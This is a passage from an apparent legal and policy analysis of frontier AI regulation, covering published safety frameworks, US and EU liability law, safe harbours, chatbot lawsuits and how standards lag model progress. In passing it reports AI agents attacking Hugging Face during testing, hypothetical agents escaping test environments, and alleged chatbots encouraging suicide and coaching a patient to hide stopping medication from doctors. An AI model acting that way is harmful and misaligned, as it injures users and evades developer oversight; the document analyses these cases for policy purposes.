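The obvious objection is that a company will not set a standard it expects to fail. It can choose high thresholds for danger or leave itself an exception. OpenAI, for instance, could relax its requirements under its clause on competitors' releases and still be following its framework. The speed of this route is also less of an advantage because a company can weaken a safeguard as quickly as it can improve one.

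The ten compulsory topics limit the developer's discretion somewhat. A framework that did not mention thresholds would break the law, and the Attorney General could argue that a page of generalities does not describe an approach to anything. Fear of embarrassment may also restrain developers, since customers and staff read these documents, but it did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pledge. Judging by privacy policies, companies facing this kind of duty learn to write long documents that reserve a great deal of freedom.

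Penalties for broken promises also discourage companies from making specific ones. The small fines limit this effect, but they also do less to deter companies from breaking their promises, and raising them would give companies another reason to be vague. Legislators could avoid this tradeoff only by adding some minimum requirements that apply whatever a company promises, such as securing model weights.

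### Federal pre-emption

Federal law overrides, or pre-empts, conflicting state law, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. As of late 2026, no federal statute appears to pre-empt the three state laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation but dropped it.

The Trump administration continues to oppose state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge them in court and outlined restrictions on federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws", according to CSIS. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress adopt a light national framework and pre-empt existing and future state AI laws. But a president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order, so the administration needs either a court ruling or an act of Congress. Until it gets one, developers have to comply with the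 state laws.

The administration became more worried about frontier models in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House considered a compulsory government review before release, but the order it issued in June created only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models. A developer can easily take part in that scheme and also meet a state duty to publish a framework, so it would struggle to argue that the two conflict.

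If Congress pre-empted the state laws without replacing them, frontier frameworks would become voluntary again, and state Attorneys General could no longer use these laws to penalise a company for breaking its own framework. However, CSIS reports that drafters of a possible federal bill are drawing on the core elements of the state laws, so Congress might instead keep the duty to publish and follow a framework but take enforcement away from the states.

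Illinois has prepared for a federal law that does not preempt its own. A developer that follows a federal law or guidance document designated by the state's emergency management agency complies with the Illinois Act to the same extent. The agency may designate only documents that are substantially equivalent to the Act or stricter and that include independent audits. The voluntary scheme of June 2026 would not meet that condition.

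## Liability for harm

The state frontier laws leave people free to sue a developer under ordinary liability law if its model injures them. A technical standard can influence whether the court makes the developer pay, even if no legislator or regulator has mentioned the standard.

An injured person usually sues for negligence or under product liability law. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant met the standard of care expected of a reasonable firm. In a strict product liability case, the court looks mainly at whether the product was defective, and the manufacturer may have to pay even if it was careful.

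### Tugs without working radios

In March 1928 the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed a safe anchorage in fair weather, ran into a gale off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. The weather bureau had broadcast a warning of strong winds, but neither tug received it, because the only radio receivers on board were the masters' own and did not work.

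Most tug companies did not supply receivers at the time, so the owner could say that it had followed common practice. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) held that this did not settle whether the owner had taken reasonable care. He accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common practice, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. The tug owner had to pay half the loss of the barges and shared liability for the coal with the barge owner, whose barges were unfit for the voyage.

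Lawyers cite the case as authority for finding an entire industry careless, although Hand found no settled custom, because one company supplied receivers and the others left the matter to their crews. The evidence against the tugs was also unusually strong. A receiver was cheap and fairly reliable, other masters had taken shelter after a milder forecast, and the master of the *Montrose* admitted that he would have done the same if he had heard the warning.

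The same reasoning could help someone injured by an AI agent that escaped from a test. If one developer used a cheap monitoring tool and its competitors did not, the injured person could argue that the competitors were too slow to adopt it. But they would also have to show that the tool would have caught the escape, which could be difficult because few AI safeguards have as clear a record as weather forecasts do.

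### How American courts use standards and statutes

The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and academics, summarises the common law in its Restatements, which courts often follow. Under section 13 of the third Restatement of Torts, as OpenCasebook quotes it, complying with custom is evidence that a defendant was not negligent but "does not preclude a finding of negligence". Under a model jury instruction from New Mexico, published by NMOneSource, compliance with industry standards is likewise evidence of ordinary care but "is not conclusive".

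Kritchevsky (2018), in *What Does Law Have to Do With It*, explains that custom includes standards written by private organisations. Some early judges cleared any defendant who had followed custom, while others refused to let the jury hear about custom at all. The modern rule lies between these positions.

Departing from a standard usually affects liability more than following one does. Kritchevsky draws on several reasons that the legal scholar Clarence Morris gave for this in the 1940s. If a defendant took fewer precautions than its competitors, a safer method was evidently feasible, and the defendant either failed to learn of it or decided against it. Holding the defendant liable would also not force the whole industry to change. A frontier developer that skipped a safety test all its competitors performed would therefore be in a weak position, although it could still argue that the test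 was useless or that its own method was better.

Breaking a safety statute has a stronger effect than departing from industry guidelines. Under section 14 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a person who violates a statute without an excuse is negligent if the statute aims to prevent the type of accident that the violation caused and to protect people like the victim. Lawyers call this negligence per se. If a child drowns in a hotel pool that the law required the hotel to fence, the jury does not consider whether leaving it unfenced was reasonable. The jury would consider that question if only a trade association's guidelines called for a fence.

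Section 15 excuses a defendant who took reasonable care to comply, or for whom complying would have been more dangerous than violating the statute. A general habit of ignoring the statute is no excuse. Most states follow this approach, but Kritchevsky counts about a dozen that treat a violation only as evidence of negligence. Under section 16, obeying a statute does not rule out negligence. For example, a driver can be negligent at the speed limit if the road is icy.

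A private standard can gain the stronger effect if a legislature ratifies it. This raises a difficult question about California's SB 53, which requires large developers to comply with their own frontier frameworks. Suppose a developer's framework promises to follow an information security standard, the developer breaks that promise, and criminals steal a model and use it to injure people. The victims could argue that the developer violated a safety statute and was therefore negligent.

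A court might reject the argument because only the Attorney General can seek a penalty under SB 53. The statute also aims to prevent catastrophes, so an accident that killed one person might not be the type it was meant to prevent. If courts accepted the argument, developers would have another reason to keep specific promises out of their frameworks.

Kritchevsky would prefer juries to treat a violation of law only as evidence of negligence, unless the legislature clearly intended more. She points out that statutes, like private standards, can be outdated or fit a particular case badly. This criticism applies well to AI, where a test written into a statute might become obsolete within months. A developer that replaced the test with a better one would then be negligent in most states, unless it could show an excuse.

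### The EU's Product Liability Directive

EU law on defective products does not require the victim to prove carelessness. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to update their national laws to match.

The new directive defines software as a product but excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to the legal information service DataGuidance, the preamble confirms that developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. A company that sells a model for use in someone else's product can also be liable if a defect in the model makes the whole product defective.

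The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage: death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, loss of property that is not used solely for work, and loss of data that is not used for work at all. A company could not claim under the directive if an AI agent attacked its servers, and neither could a job applicant whose only complaint was discrimination.

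Few claimants could prove a defect in an AI model without the developer's records. Article 9 therefore lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. An injured user could use this route to obtain test results that a signatory of the code of practice normally shows only to the AI Office.

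The court also presumes a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the damage that occurred. For example, a patient might show that a hospital's diagnostic system was trained on unsuitable scans, in breach of the AI Act. The manufacturer could still try to prove that the system was safe. But the AI Act's high-risk duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest, so this presumption will be of little use against such systems before then.

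The duties in Article 55 already apply to frontier models, but it is unclear whether a court would regard them as product safety requirements. The code of practice and harmonised standards are voluntary, so departing from them does not by itself create a presumption of defect, though a claimant can still use the code or standards as evidence. In cases of unusual technical complexity, the court must presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant would face excessive difficulty in proving it and shows that it is likely.

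The table compares the main effects in the two systems.

| What the firm did | US negligence law | EU Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| It departed from a voluntary standard | This is evidence of negligence | The claimant can use this as evidence but gains no presumption |
| It followed a voluntary standard | This is evidence of care, but not conclusive | The product can still be defective |
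| It broke a mandatory safety rule | In most states this is negligence in itself, if the rule aimed to prevent that type of accident | The court presumes a defect if the rule aimed to prevent that damage; the firm can rebut this |
| It obeyed a mandatory safety rule | This is evidence of care, but not conclusive | This is a defence only if obeying the rule caused the defect |

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

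Under Article 11, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is objective, so a developer cannot rely on its own failure to read the research.

If a manufacturer still controls a product after release, which includes being able to update it, the relevant knowledge covers later discoveries too. Suppose a company releases a model in January and runs it on its own servers. In March, researchers publish a way to defeat the model's safeguards. The company changes nothing, and a user suffers harm in June as a result. The company could not defend itself by saying that the weakness was unknown in January. A developer that had published the model's weights and could no longer update other people's copies would have a better argument.

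Poor testing methods help the manufacturer, because the defence may succeed if no existing test could have revealed a model's dangerous behaviour. The victim then bears the loss even though the product was defective. The European Union lets member states remove the defence for specific categories of products if doing so is proportionate and serves the public interest. They must notify the Commission and wait up to six months. A government could try to remove the defence for frontier models, so that developers rather than victims would pay for undiscoverable defects.

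The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Businesses and other claimants outside the Product Liability Directive must therefore rely on each member state's own fault rules.

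### Safe harbours

Legislators can also protect a firm from liability if it follows a standard. Fryc's survey of American laws and bills helps to distinguish the several forms this protection can take.

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and an injured user sues the developer, which had followed NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. If compliance is only evidence of care, the jury weighs it with the other evidence. If compliance creates a rebuttable presumption, the jury starts by assuming that the developer met its duty, and the user has to prove otherwise. If compliance is a full defence, the user loses once the developer proves that it complied, even if the framework did nothing to prevent such advice.

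Texas provides a defence of the last kind, but only against regulatory action under its own AI statute, so it would not defeat this user's claim. Fryc describes bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would give a safe harbour from product liability suits. To qualify, a developer would have to test and audit its system "consistent with industry best practices" and send the state's Attorney General a data sheet covering the system's intended uses, training data, foreseeable risks and adversarial test results. Companies that deploy the system would need only a risk management framework that incorporates outside standards.

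Washington's HB 2157, a bill on automated decisions, would instead presume that developers and deployers who follow the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 conform to the statute. Deployers would also get an expressly rebuttable presumption if their risk management framework meets one of these standards or another of similar rigour. This is similar to the EU's presumption of conformity, except that the legislature would choose the standards without commissioning them or checking each new edition.

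A safe harbour gives companies a good reason to adopt a standard early, and the data sheets would give states information they otherwise lack. But a full defence based on industry best practices would bring back the rule that Hand rejected, because a company could avoid liability by being no more careless than its competitors. The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are poor candidates for the same reason, since both let a company decide how much risk is acceptable.

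Without a safe harbour, complying with standards helps companies less than some may hope. Most states let juries hear about industry standards, but a minority do not. Since that is the main evidence, Fryc's claim that following established standards can be "dispositive" in most strict liability cases about AI seems too strong. Complying can also help a company avoid punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct. But courts have made exceptions for manufacturers that resisted safer designs to save money, or knew of a remaining danger and did not warn anyone.

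### AI software as a product

American courts have no equivalent of the EU directive, which classifies software as a product. The first prominent test came when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her teenage son's suicide. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, he began using the Character.AI chatbot app shortly after he turned 14, and his mental health then declined severely. Character Technologies argued that strict product liability covers only tangible goods, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains.

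In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of a federal court in Florida, let most of the claims proceed and dismissed only a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress (Bloomberg Law, *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide*, 2025). She treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". A missing age check would count as a defect, while a character's opinion about suicide would count as an idea or expression. The distinction is harder to apply to the model itself, because a developer's design choices largely determine the model's output.

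Google also had to remain in the case, although it did not build the app. One question identified in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* is whether a company can be liable as a component maker when someone else builds its language model into a larger system. The answer matters to frontier developers because they sell access to their models to thousands of other companies.

The ruling came at an early stage, when a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes it as part of a trend of courts extending their reasoning about the design of social media platforms to AI. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, however, warned that early victories might give claimants "false hope". In March 2026, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*,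 an article from the University of Minnesota's law school, said it was still unclear whether strict liability applies to language models.

Courts have had many opportunities to decide since then. In February 2026, a California judge coordinated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI, including one by the parents of Adam Raine, as the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicide, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) reports that the families were still in court with the company in late 2026.

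In April, a federal judge in California also allowed a related suit about a man who killed his mother and himself to proceed. The ruling, as described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026), was about whether the case duplicated one in a state court. It did not settle whether ChatGPT is a product.

In October 2026, OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product, much less a defective one", as Field (2026) put it in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. After claimants amended their suits, OpenAI asked the court in November to dismiss the amended versions too, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*. No American appeal court appears to have decided whether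 a general-purpose chatbot is a product.

State governments have used consumer law, which avoids part of the problem because they can challenge what a company told its customers. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight Attorneys General sued OpenAI in their own state courts on 14 October. They allege that it marketed ChatGPT as safe despite a design that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks.

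### A developer's own rules as evidence

Plaintiffs can use a developer's published rules against it in court even when no statute makes those rules binding. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes a complaint by the parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026. They allege that ChatGPT planned how she could stop taking her medication over about 25 days and urged her to hide this from her doctors.

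The parents rely partly on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for how its models should behave. Under the Model Spec, users cannot override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on regulated medical advice has less weight. The parents argue that OpenAI knew how to build a firm limit and should have built one for prescription drugs.

These allegations are unproven, and OpenAI said it had since discontinued the model. It could also argue that recognising copyrighted text is easier than deciding when a conversation about a drug becomes medical advice. Still, the argument behind the allegations resembles Morris's point about feasibility, except that it compares the company's conduct with its own practice elsewhere rather than with its competitors' practice. Publishing detailed rules makes such comparisons easier, so liability can discourage the openness that the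 state frontier laws try to encourage.

### Which harms lead back to a developer

Harm is easiest to trace when a developer's own system causes it directly. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody had to work out which model was responsible, and no outside criminal had directed it. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He accuses it of knowingly testing experimental technology without the necessary safeguards and monitoring, according to tv3.lt's Lithuanian news report *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*.

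OpenAI's spokesman replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out one company for a problem that all the major AI laboratories face. As a legal defence, that would be an appeal to industry custom. Under the rule in *The T.J. Hooper*, it might help OpenAI somewhat, but a court could still find that all the laboratories had been careless.

When a user is harmed, the company usually has a record of the conversation, but the parties can still disagree about whether the chatbot caused a suicide or the user would have died anyway. Liability is even harder to establish when a user commits a crime against someone else. In the Florida shooting cases, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, as Curley (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

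Causation would probably be hardest to prove when a model is misused for a biological attack. Investigators might never find the attacker's computer, or might find that he had used several models along with textbooks. Even with a complete record, the victims would have to show that a safer model would have made a difference. The EU directive helps them a little, because a manufacturer's liability does not shrink when someone else's act contributed to the damage. But they would first have to show that a defect in the model was a cause.

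Some harms give nobody a realistic claim. If millions of people gradually received misleading political information from a model, few of them could show an injury that a court would compensate. Harmful manipulation is among the risks in the EU's code of practice, so liability covers only part of what regulators want frontier developers to manage.

### Damage larger than the company

Even when victims can prove their case, a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a model will cause $1 trillion of damage, and a $30 million safeguard would prevent it. The expected damage is $100 million, so the safeguard is worth much more to society than it costs.

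The developer faces a different calculation. Its expected liability is

probability of the accident × probability that the victims win × the smaller of the damage and the company's assets.

If the company has $100 billion, this comes to $10 million when the victims are certain to win and $5 million when they have only an even chance of proving their case. A company that considered only damages would not buy the safeguard.

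Managers have other reasons to avoid a catastrophe, including their own safety and reputation. But a high market value would not ensure that a company could compensate victims, because much of that value could disappear after the accident. Larger awards would not help once the company had no money left to pay them.

Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer would have to pay up to the insured amount and could charge careful developers less. It might also require developers to comply with a technical standard, which would give the standard force through a private contract. But an insurer has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe before it can set a price, and it has no better data on past accidents than anyone else. So it would probably exclude the largest losses or cap its payouts.

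An EU directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims when the liable companies are insolvent, preferably without public money. Such a scheme helps victims, but it makes developers more careful only if riskier ones have to contribute more. The directive leaves nuclear accidents to international conventions where those apply, and the conventions require plant operators to hold insurance or other financial security. Frontier AI has no comparable arrangement.

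### Care without a regulator's instructions

The best argument for liability is that nobody has to choose a safety test in advance or keep it up to date. The developer, which knows its model best, has to pay for the harm it causes and can look for the cheapest way to prevent it. If a new danger appears, the duty of care already covers it. Lawsuits can also reveal internal warnings that an outside regulator might never have asked for, because a court can order a company to produce them.

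Courts award damages after someone has been hurt, so liability can prevent harm only if a company expects to pay and acts on that expectation. For frontier models, both the risk and the law are uncertain, and a developer cannot tell from existing cases which tests a jury will think it should have run. Courts are also slow. In The T.J. Hooper, Judge Learned Hand gave his judgment more than four years after the barges sank.

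Lawsuits over smaller accidents could make up for some of this delay. If a court ruled on an escaped agent that damaged a few servers, every developer would learn something about the containment courts expect, possibly before a more capable agent escaped. Developers would learn much less from that ruling about a danger with no minor version, such as a model that helps someone start a pandemic, because the first lawsuit over that danger would come after people had died.

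## How well each route keeps up with technical change

The tug case took more than four years, and standards committees can be almost as slow. The European Commission adopted its first request for AI standards on 22 May 2023, according to Pouget and colleagues. Its first citation of a finished standard took effect about 41 months later, on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The code of practice was much quicker, taking about 11 months from the call for participants in July 2024 to the final text, which the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) dates to 10 July 2025. By contrast, the second edition of IEC 61508 came twelve years after the first.

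### How far AI models advanced in the meantime

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, provides a rough scale for these periods. It estimates the length of software task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Dividing a period by 131 days gives the number of doublings.

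| Period | Days | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request for AI standards to first citation | 1,241 | 9.5 | About 700 times |
| Call for participants to finished code of practice | About 345 | 2.6 | About 6 times |
| Proposal of the Digital Omnibus to its entry into force | 250 | 1.9 | About 4 times |
| First to second edition of IEC 61508 | About 4,380 | 33 | No meaningful figure |

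At this rate, if models could manage one-minute tasks when the Commission requested the standards, they would have been able to manage tasks of nearly 12 hours by the first citation. While the chairs wrote the code, the task length would have grown from one minute to about six. In the last row, 33 doublings would turn a one-minute task into one that takes a person more than 10,000 years, so that row is not a forecast.

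The figures are approximate. METR fitted the 131-day trend before it corrected its method in March 2026, and the correction lowered its values for recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. METR (May 2026) now calls values above 16 hours unreliable, so the last part of the 41 months is an extrapolation. But the comparison doesn't depend on the exact rate. If task length had doubled only every 200 days, it would still have doubled about six times before the first citation and less than twice while the chairs wrote the code.

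Task length also measures skill at software, which is different from danger. How soon a particular test stops working matters more for the law. For example, METR published its revised method in January 2026, and by May the method could no longer measure the strongest models reliably. That period was not much longer than the twelve weeks national bodies had to comment on the draft of EN 18286.

The 41-month count starts from the Commission's first request, which may seem unfair because the AI Act was still unfinished. Counting from August 2024, when the Act entered into force, the first citation took about 26 months, or six doublings. The count could also start in May 2022, when the Commission released a first draft of the request, according to Pouget and colleagues. They record that the draft came back the next month with amendments and questions, so the request alone took a year. The code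 was at least twice as fast on any of these counts.

The EU amended its AI Act through the Digital Omnibus in about eight months, while the committee was still working on most of the standards. This counts against the common argument that technical detail should be left to standards because legislation changes too slowly. The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and the Parliament and the Council adopted it on 16 and 29 June 2026 (Mondaq, *The AI Digital Omnibus*). It took effect on 27 July (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations*). However, much of the Omnibus moved deadlines, which is easier than agreeing on a test, and legislators had to finish before the old deadline of 2 August. They would probably not act as quickly each time a safety method became obsolete.

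### The duty, the document and the interpretation

A new safety method can change what the law requires in three ways, which work at different speeds. The legal duty itself may come to require the method, a standards body may add it to the standard that supports the duty, or a regulator or court may announce that firms must use it.

| Legal route | How fast the duty changes | How fast the document changes | How fast a regulator or court interprets it |
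|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonably practicable duties | At once, when a better safeguard becomes affordable | Ordinary guidance can change at any time; an approved code needs consultation and ministerial consent | Very slowly; courts have not said what ratio is grossly disproportionate since the 1949 case |
| Recognised good engineering practice | When the profession accepts a new practice | Often over years; eight separated the 1996 and 2004 editions of S84.01 | OSHA answered ISA's letter in about a year; the review commission took 26 years to interpret the phrase |
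| State-of-the-art clause | At once, when a better method becomes available | The clause needs no document | The Kalkar decision came more than five years after the permit |
| Presumption of conformity | When legislators amend the requirements, though some refer to the state of the art | 41 months to the first AI citation | Guidance on which AI systems count as high-risk missed its deadline |
| EU code of practice | At once, because Article 55 refers to the state of the art | About 11 months for the first version | Within weeks for some informal guidance; no court has yet ruled |
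| Developer's published framework | The statute stays the same, but the company can change its own promises | Within days, if the company wishes | No court appears to have interpreted a framework yet |
| Liability for harm | At once, when a reasonable firm would act differently | The duty needs no document | More than four years in the tug case |

Schuett and colleagues argue that broad principles adapt better than specific rules. The second column of the table supports this, since the duties that adapt at once are all broad. However, the last column shows that courts have taken longest to explain some of these duties.

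### Duties that change before anyone defines them

If a university group published a cheap monitoring tool in January that caught most attempts by AI agents to leave a test environment, British and American law might both require developers to use it by spring, without a legislative vote or a committee meeting. In theory, the law would have kept up with the technology almost perfectly.

But nobody has told the developers. One company may install the tool while another tries it, decides that it raises too many false alarms and goes on as before. Both can honestly believe that they comply with the law, and they may find out who was right only after an accident, an investigation, a trial and an appeal. In BP-Husky, the final ruling came nine years after the inspection and concerned wording that had been in force since 1992.

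Late answers were still useful to refineries because relief valves worked in much the same way in 2018 as in 2009. But if a court ruled in 2035 on a monitoring tool from 2026, probably nobody would still be using the tool. The court's general reasoning could still apply, as Hand's remark about lagging industries does even though the radio receivers are obsolete, but its findings about a particular safeguard would be of little use to developers.

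Regulators can clarify the law sooner than courts, although they also run late. The European Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk, but missed the deadline because officials wanted more time to deal with comments. It was the Commission's second missed deadline for the document, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. A draft appeared on 19 May, 15 weeks late, and clarifies points that the Act leaves open. For instance, Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that software for making a household gas appliance burn more efficiently would count as a safety component, because its failure could cause carbon monoxide poisoning.

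### When a cited standard outlasts good practice

Unlike an open duty, a cited standard gives a firm clear instructions, but those instructions may remain in place after they have become bad advice.

The Commission might cite a cybersecurity standard that requires providers to test their systems against a fixed list of attacks. Six months later, researchers might publish an attack that isn't on the list and defeats most of the systems that passed. The Act would still require those systems to be secure, but a provider that followed the standard would keep its presumption of conformity. Without the citation, the provider would have to explain why it had ignored the new attack.

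An authority could use the new research to rebut the presumption for one product. But until the Commission restricted or withdrew the citation, other providers could keep using the old list for new products. Some would do more because their customers also care about security, but the legal incentive to do so would be weak.

An old edition of a standard can keep giving manufacturers legal protection after a better one exists. Manufacturers could rely on the 2007 text of EN 1127-1, on explosive atmospheres, for 32 months after the 2011 edition gained a presumption of conformity. At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would double about seven times in that period. Such an overlap is reasonable for industrial equipment, which takes time to redesign, but the Commission could set a much shorter one for software that a provider can update in a week.

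The first AI standards may also contain known faults, because the accelerated procedure of October 2025 can leave corrections to the next version. CEN-CENELEC called the procedure exceptional and temporary, and promised that the committee would start preparing the next version immediately after publication. The corrected version would still need its own citation before it gave a presumption of conformity.

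Even a newly cited standard can leave the law unsettled. In December 2026 the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) stated that providers who follow EN 18286 will be presumed to conform with Article 17. It did not mention that Article 40(1), read literally, creates no presumption for that article. A provider could therefore follow a new standard, cited only two months earlier, and still need a court to decide what protection it had gained.

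### Whether process standards age more slowly

Defenders of standards can reply that much of this criticism concerns technical standards, which prescribe particular tests or limits. Process standards, which cover how a company organises its work, should stay useful for longer. One example is EN 18286, on quality management, which CEN-CENELEC's announcement describes as not specific to any sector.

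Rules that set a general duty usually need less revision than rules that list specific methods. For example, a rule could require a company to have people outside the development team try to break a system before release, and to record what they find and act on it. That rule would have suited the models of 2023 and still suits those of 2026. If it had listed the attacks to try, it would have needed several revisions in the same period.

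Processes can still become outdated if they are based on a wrong idea of where danger arises. Many product safety procedures concentrate on release, which makes sense for a toy or a drill. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested. A developer whose serious checks began at release could have followed its whole procedure and missed the attack.

The larger drawback of durability is that a general standard lasts partly because it does not set how well a system must perform. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that a standard covering AI in every sector can prescribe procedures but not a level of performance that makes sense everywhere. For example, a miss rate that may be acceptable in software that detects harmful posts would be unacceptable in a system that diagnoses disease.

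A process standard might require developers to test regularly whether criminals can misuse a model. If it requires only that they run the tests and keep records, a developer that collects new attacks every month and one that still uses its list from 2024 both comply, and an auditor may find no fault in the second developer's records.

One of the two remedies Bisconti and Galisai propose is a set of shorter documents, called profiles, that add thresholds for a particular use to the general standard. A hospital profile, for example, could set a minimum rate for detecting disease and refer to the general standard for the test method. Committees could revise these profiles more quickly than the general standard, and the profiles would hold the content that goes out of date fastest. Some delay would remain, because the thresholds would go out of date just as fast, and in the EU each revised profile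 would need a new citation to carry a presumption of conformity. General-purpose models also have no single sector, so a profile for them would have to address a danger, such as cyberattacks, rather than an industry.

Their other remedy is to require providers to keep libraries of simulated threats and periodically update them to cover new kinds of attack. This process rule lets the technical content change without a new edition of the standard, so it should keep up better than a profile. The second developer above could no longer rely on its 2024 list. But it could add a few easy attacks each year and call the library updated, unless an assessor could compare its choices with real attacks. That comparison requires judging the state of the art, so even a process rule eventually depends on a technical judgment.

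The EU code's drafters also gave up some precision. The introduction to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) said that the draft had no key performance indicators, which would have measured how well a company kept its commitments, and that the final code should not have any either. The chairs strengthened the reporting commitments instead. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, the Commission later accepted that choice and found the reporting commitments adequate for the time being. Indicators would probably have become outdated before any other part of the code, but they would also have been the easiest part for an outsider to check.

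### Updating the code of practice

The European Commission acknowledges in its published answers about the code that it will need periodic updates, although the chairs tried to make it as future-proof as possible. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years. It may also facilitate a formal update in response to new technology, changed risks or experience with the Act, and may propose a streamlined procedure. The chairs' third draft already included an appendix with recommendations to the AI Office on reviewing and adapting the code.

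Two years is enough for 5.6 doublings by METR's measure, or growth of nearly 50 times, and a review only starts the process of revision. If the AI Office began its first review in July 2027 and took 11 months to produce a new text, as it did the first time, signatories would receive it in June 2028, about 35 months after the original code. That is eight doublings, not far short of the 9.5 for the first harmonised standard. The EU wrote the code quickly because it started with nothing and had a statutory deadline. A revision will not have the same urgency, and it will have no faster procedure unless the AI Office creates one.

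The AI Office does not appear to have formally revised the code since July 2025. It has adapted the code by explaining what the existing text requires, mainly through a taskforce of companies that have signed the code. The taskforce held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026. According to the German trade article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office published a report on the meeting on 3 August, in which it explained that information about how people use a model can be included in monitoring after release and used to assess systemic risk.

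The AI Office also addressed marginal-risk clauses, which judge a model by how much danger it adds to what is already available. A developer could use such a clause to relax its safeguards after a competitor released an equally dangerous model without safeguards. The AI Office said that companies may rely on these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with strict requirements for evidence and procedure. This reading is significant because OpenAI's framework has a clause on competitors' releases. The AI Office published the reading within three weeks of the meeting.

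Other parts of the code have taken longer to clarify. Commitment 8 covers who in a company is responsible for systemic risk. Companies had been following it, or trying to, since August 2025, but the European Commission did not publish *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which works out how they should interpret this seemingly simple process rule, until more than 15 months after the code appeared. The study analyses the commitment's wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and offers a checklist.

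Informal guidance of this kind is quick because the AI Office does not need a new text or adequacy assessment. For the same reason, it has less authority, and a signatory that disagrees can argue that it promised to follow the code, not a meeting report. Meta did not sign the code, so it has no seat on the signatories' taskforce, but the discussions there will probably influence what the Commission accepts as an adequate alternative.

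The code's shortest update cycle applies to the frameworks that signatories write for themselves. According to Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*, a company must assess its framework at least every 12 months once its model is on the market, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework has been or will be materially undermined. Task length would double 2.8 times in those 12 months, growing about sevenfold, so the earlier trigger matters more than the annual date. That trigger works only if a company notices that its safeguards are failing, and Virkkunen's remark that developers did not always know what their agents were doing is a reason to doubt that companies will notice.

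## What each route does when safety cannot be measured reliably

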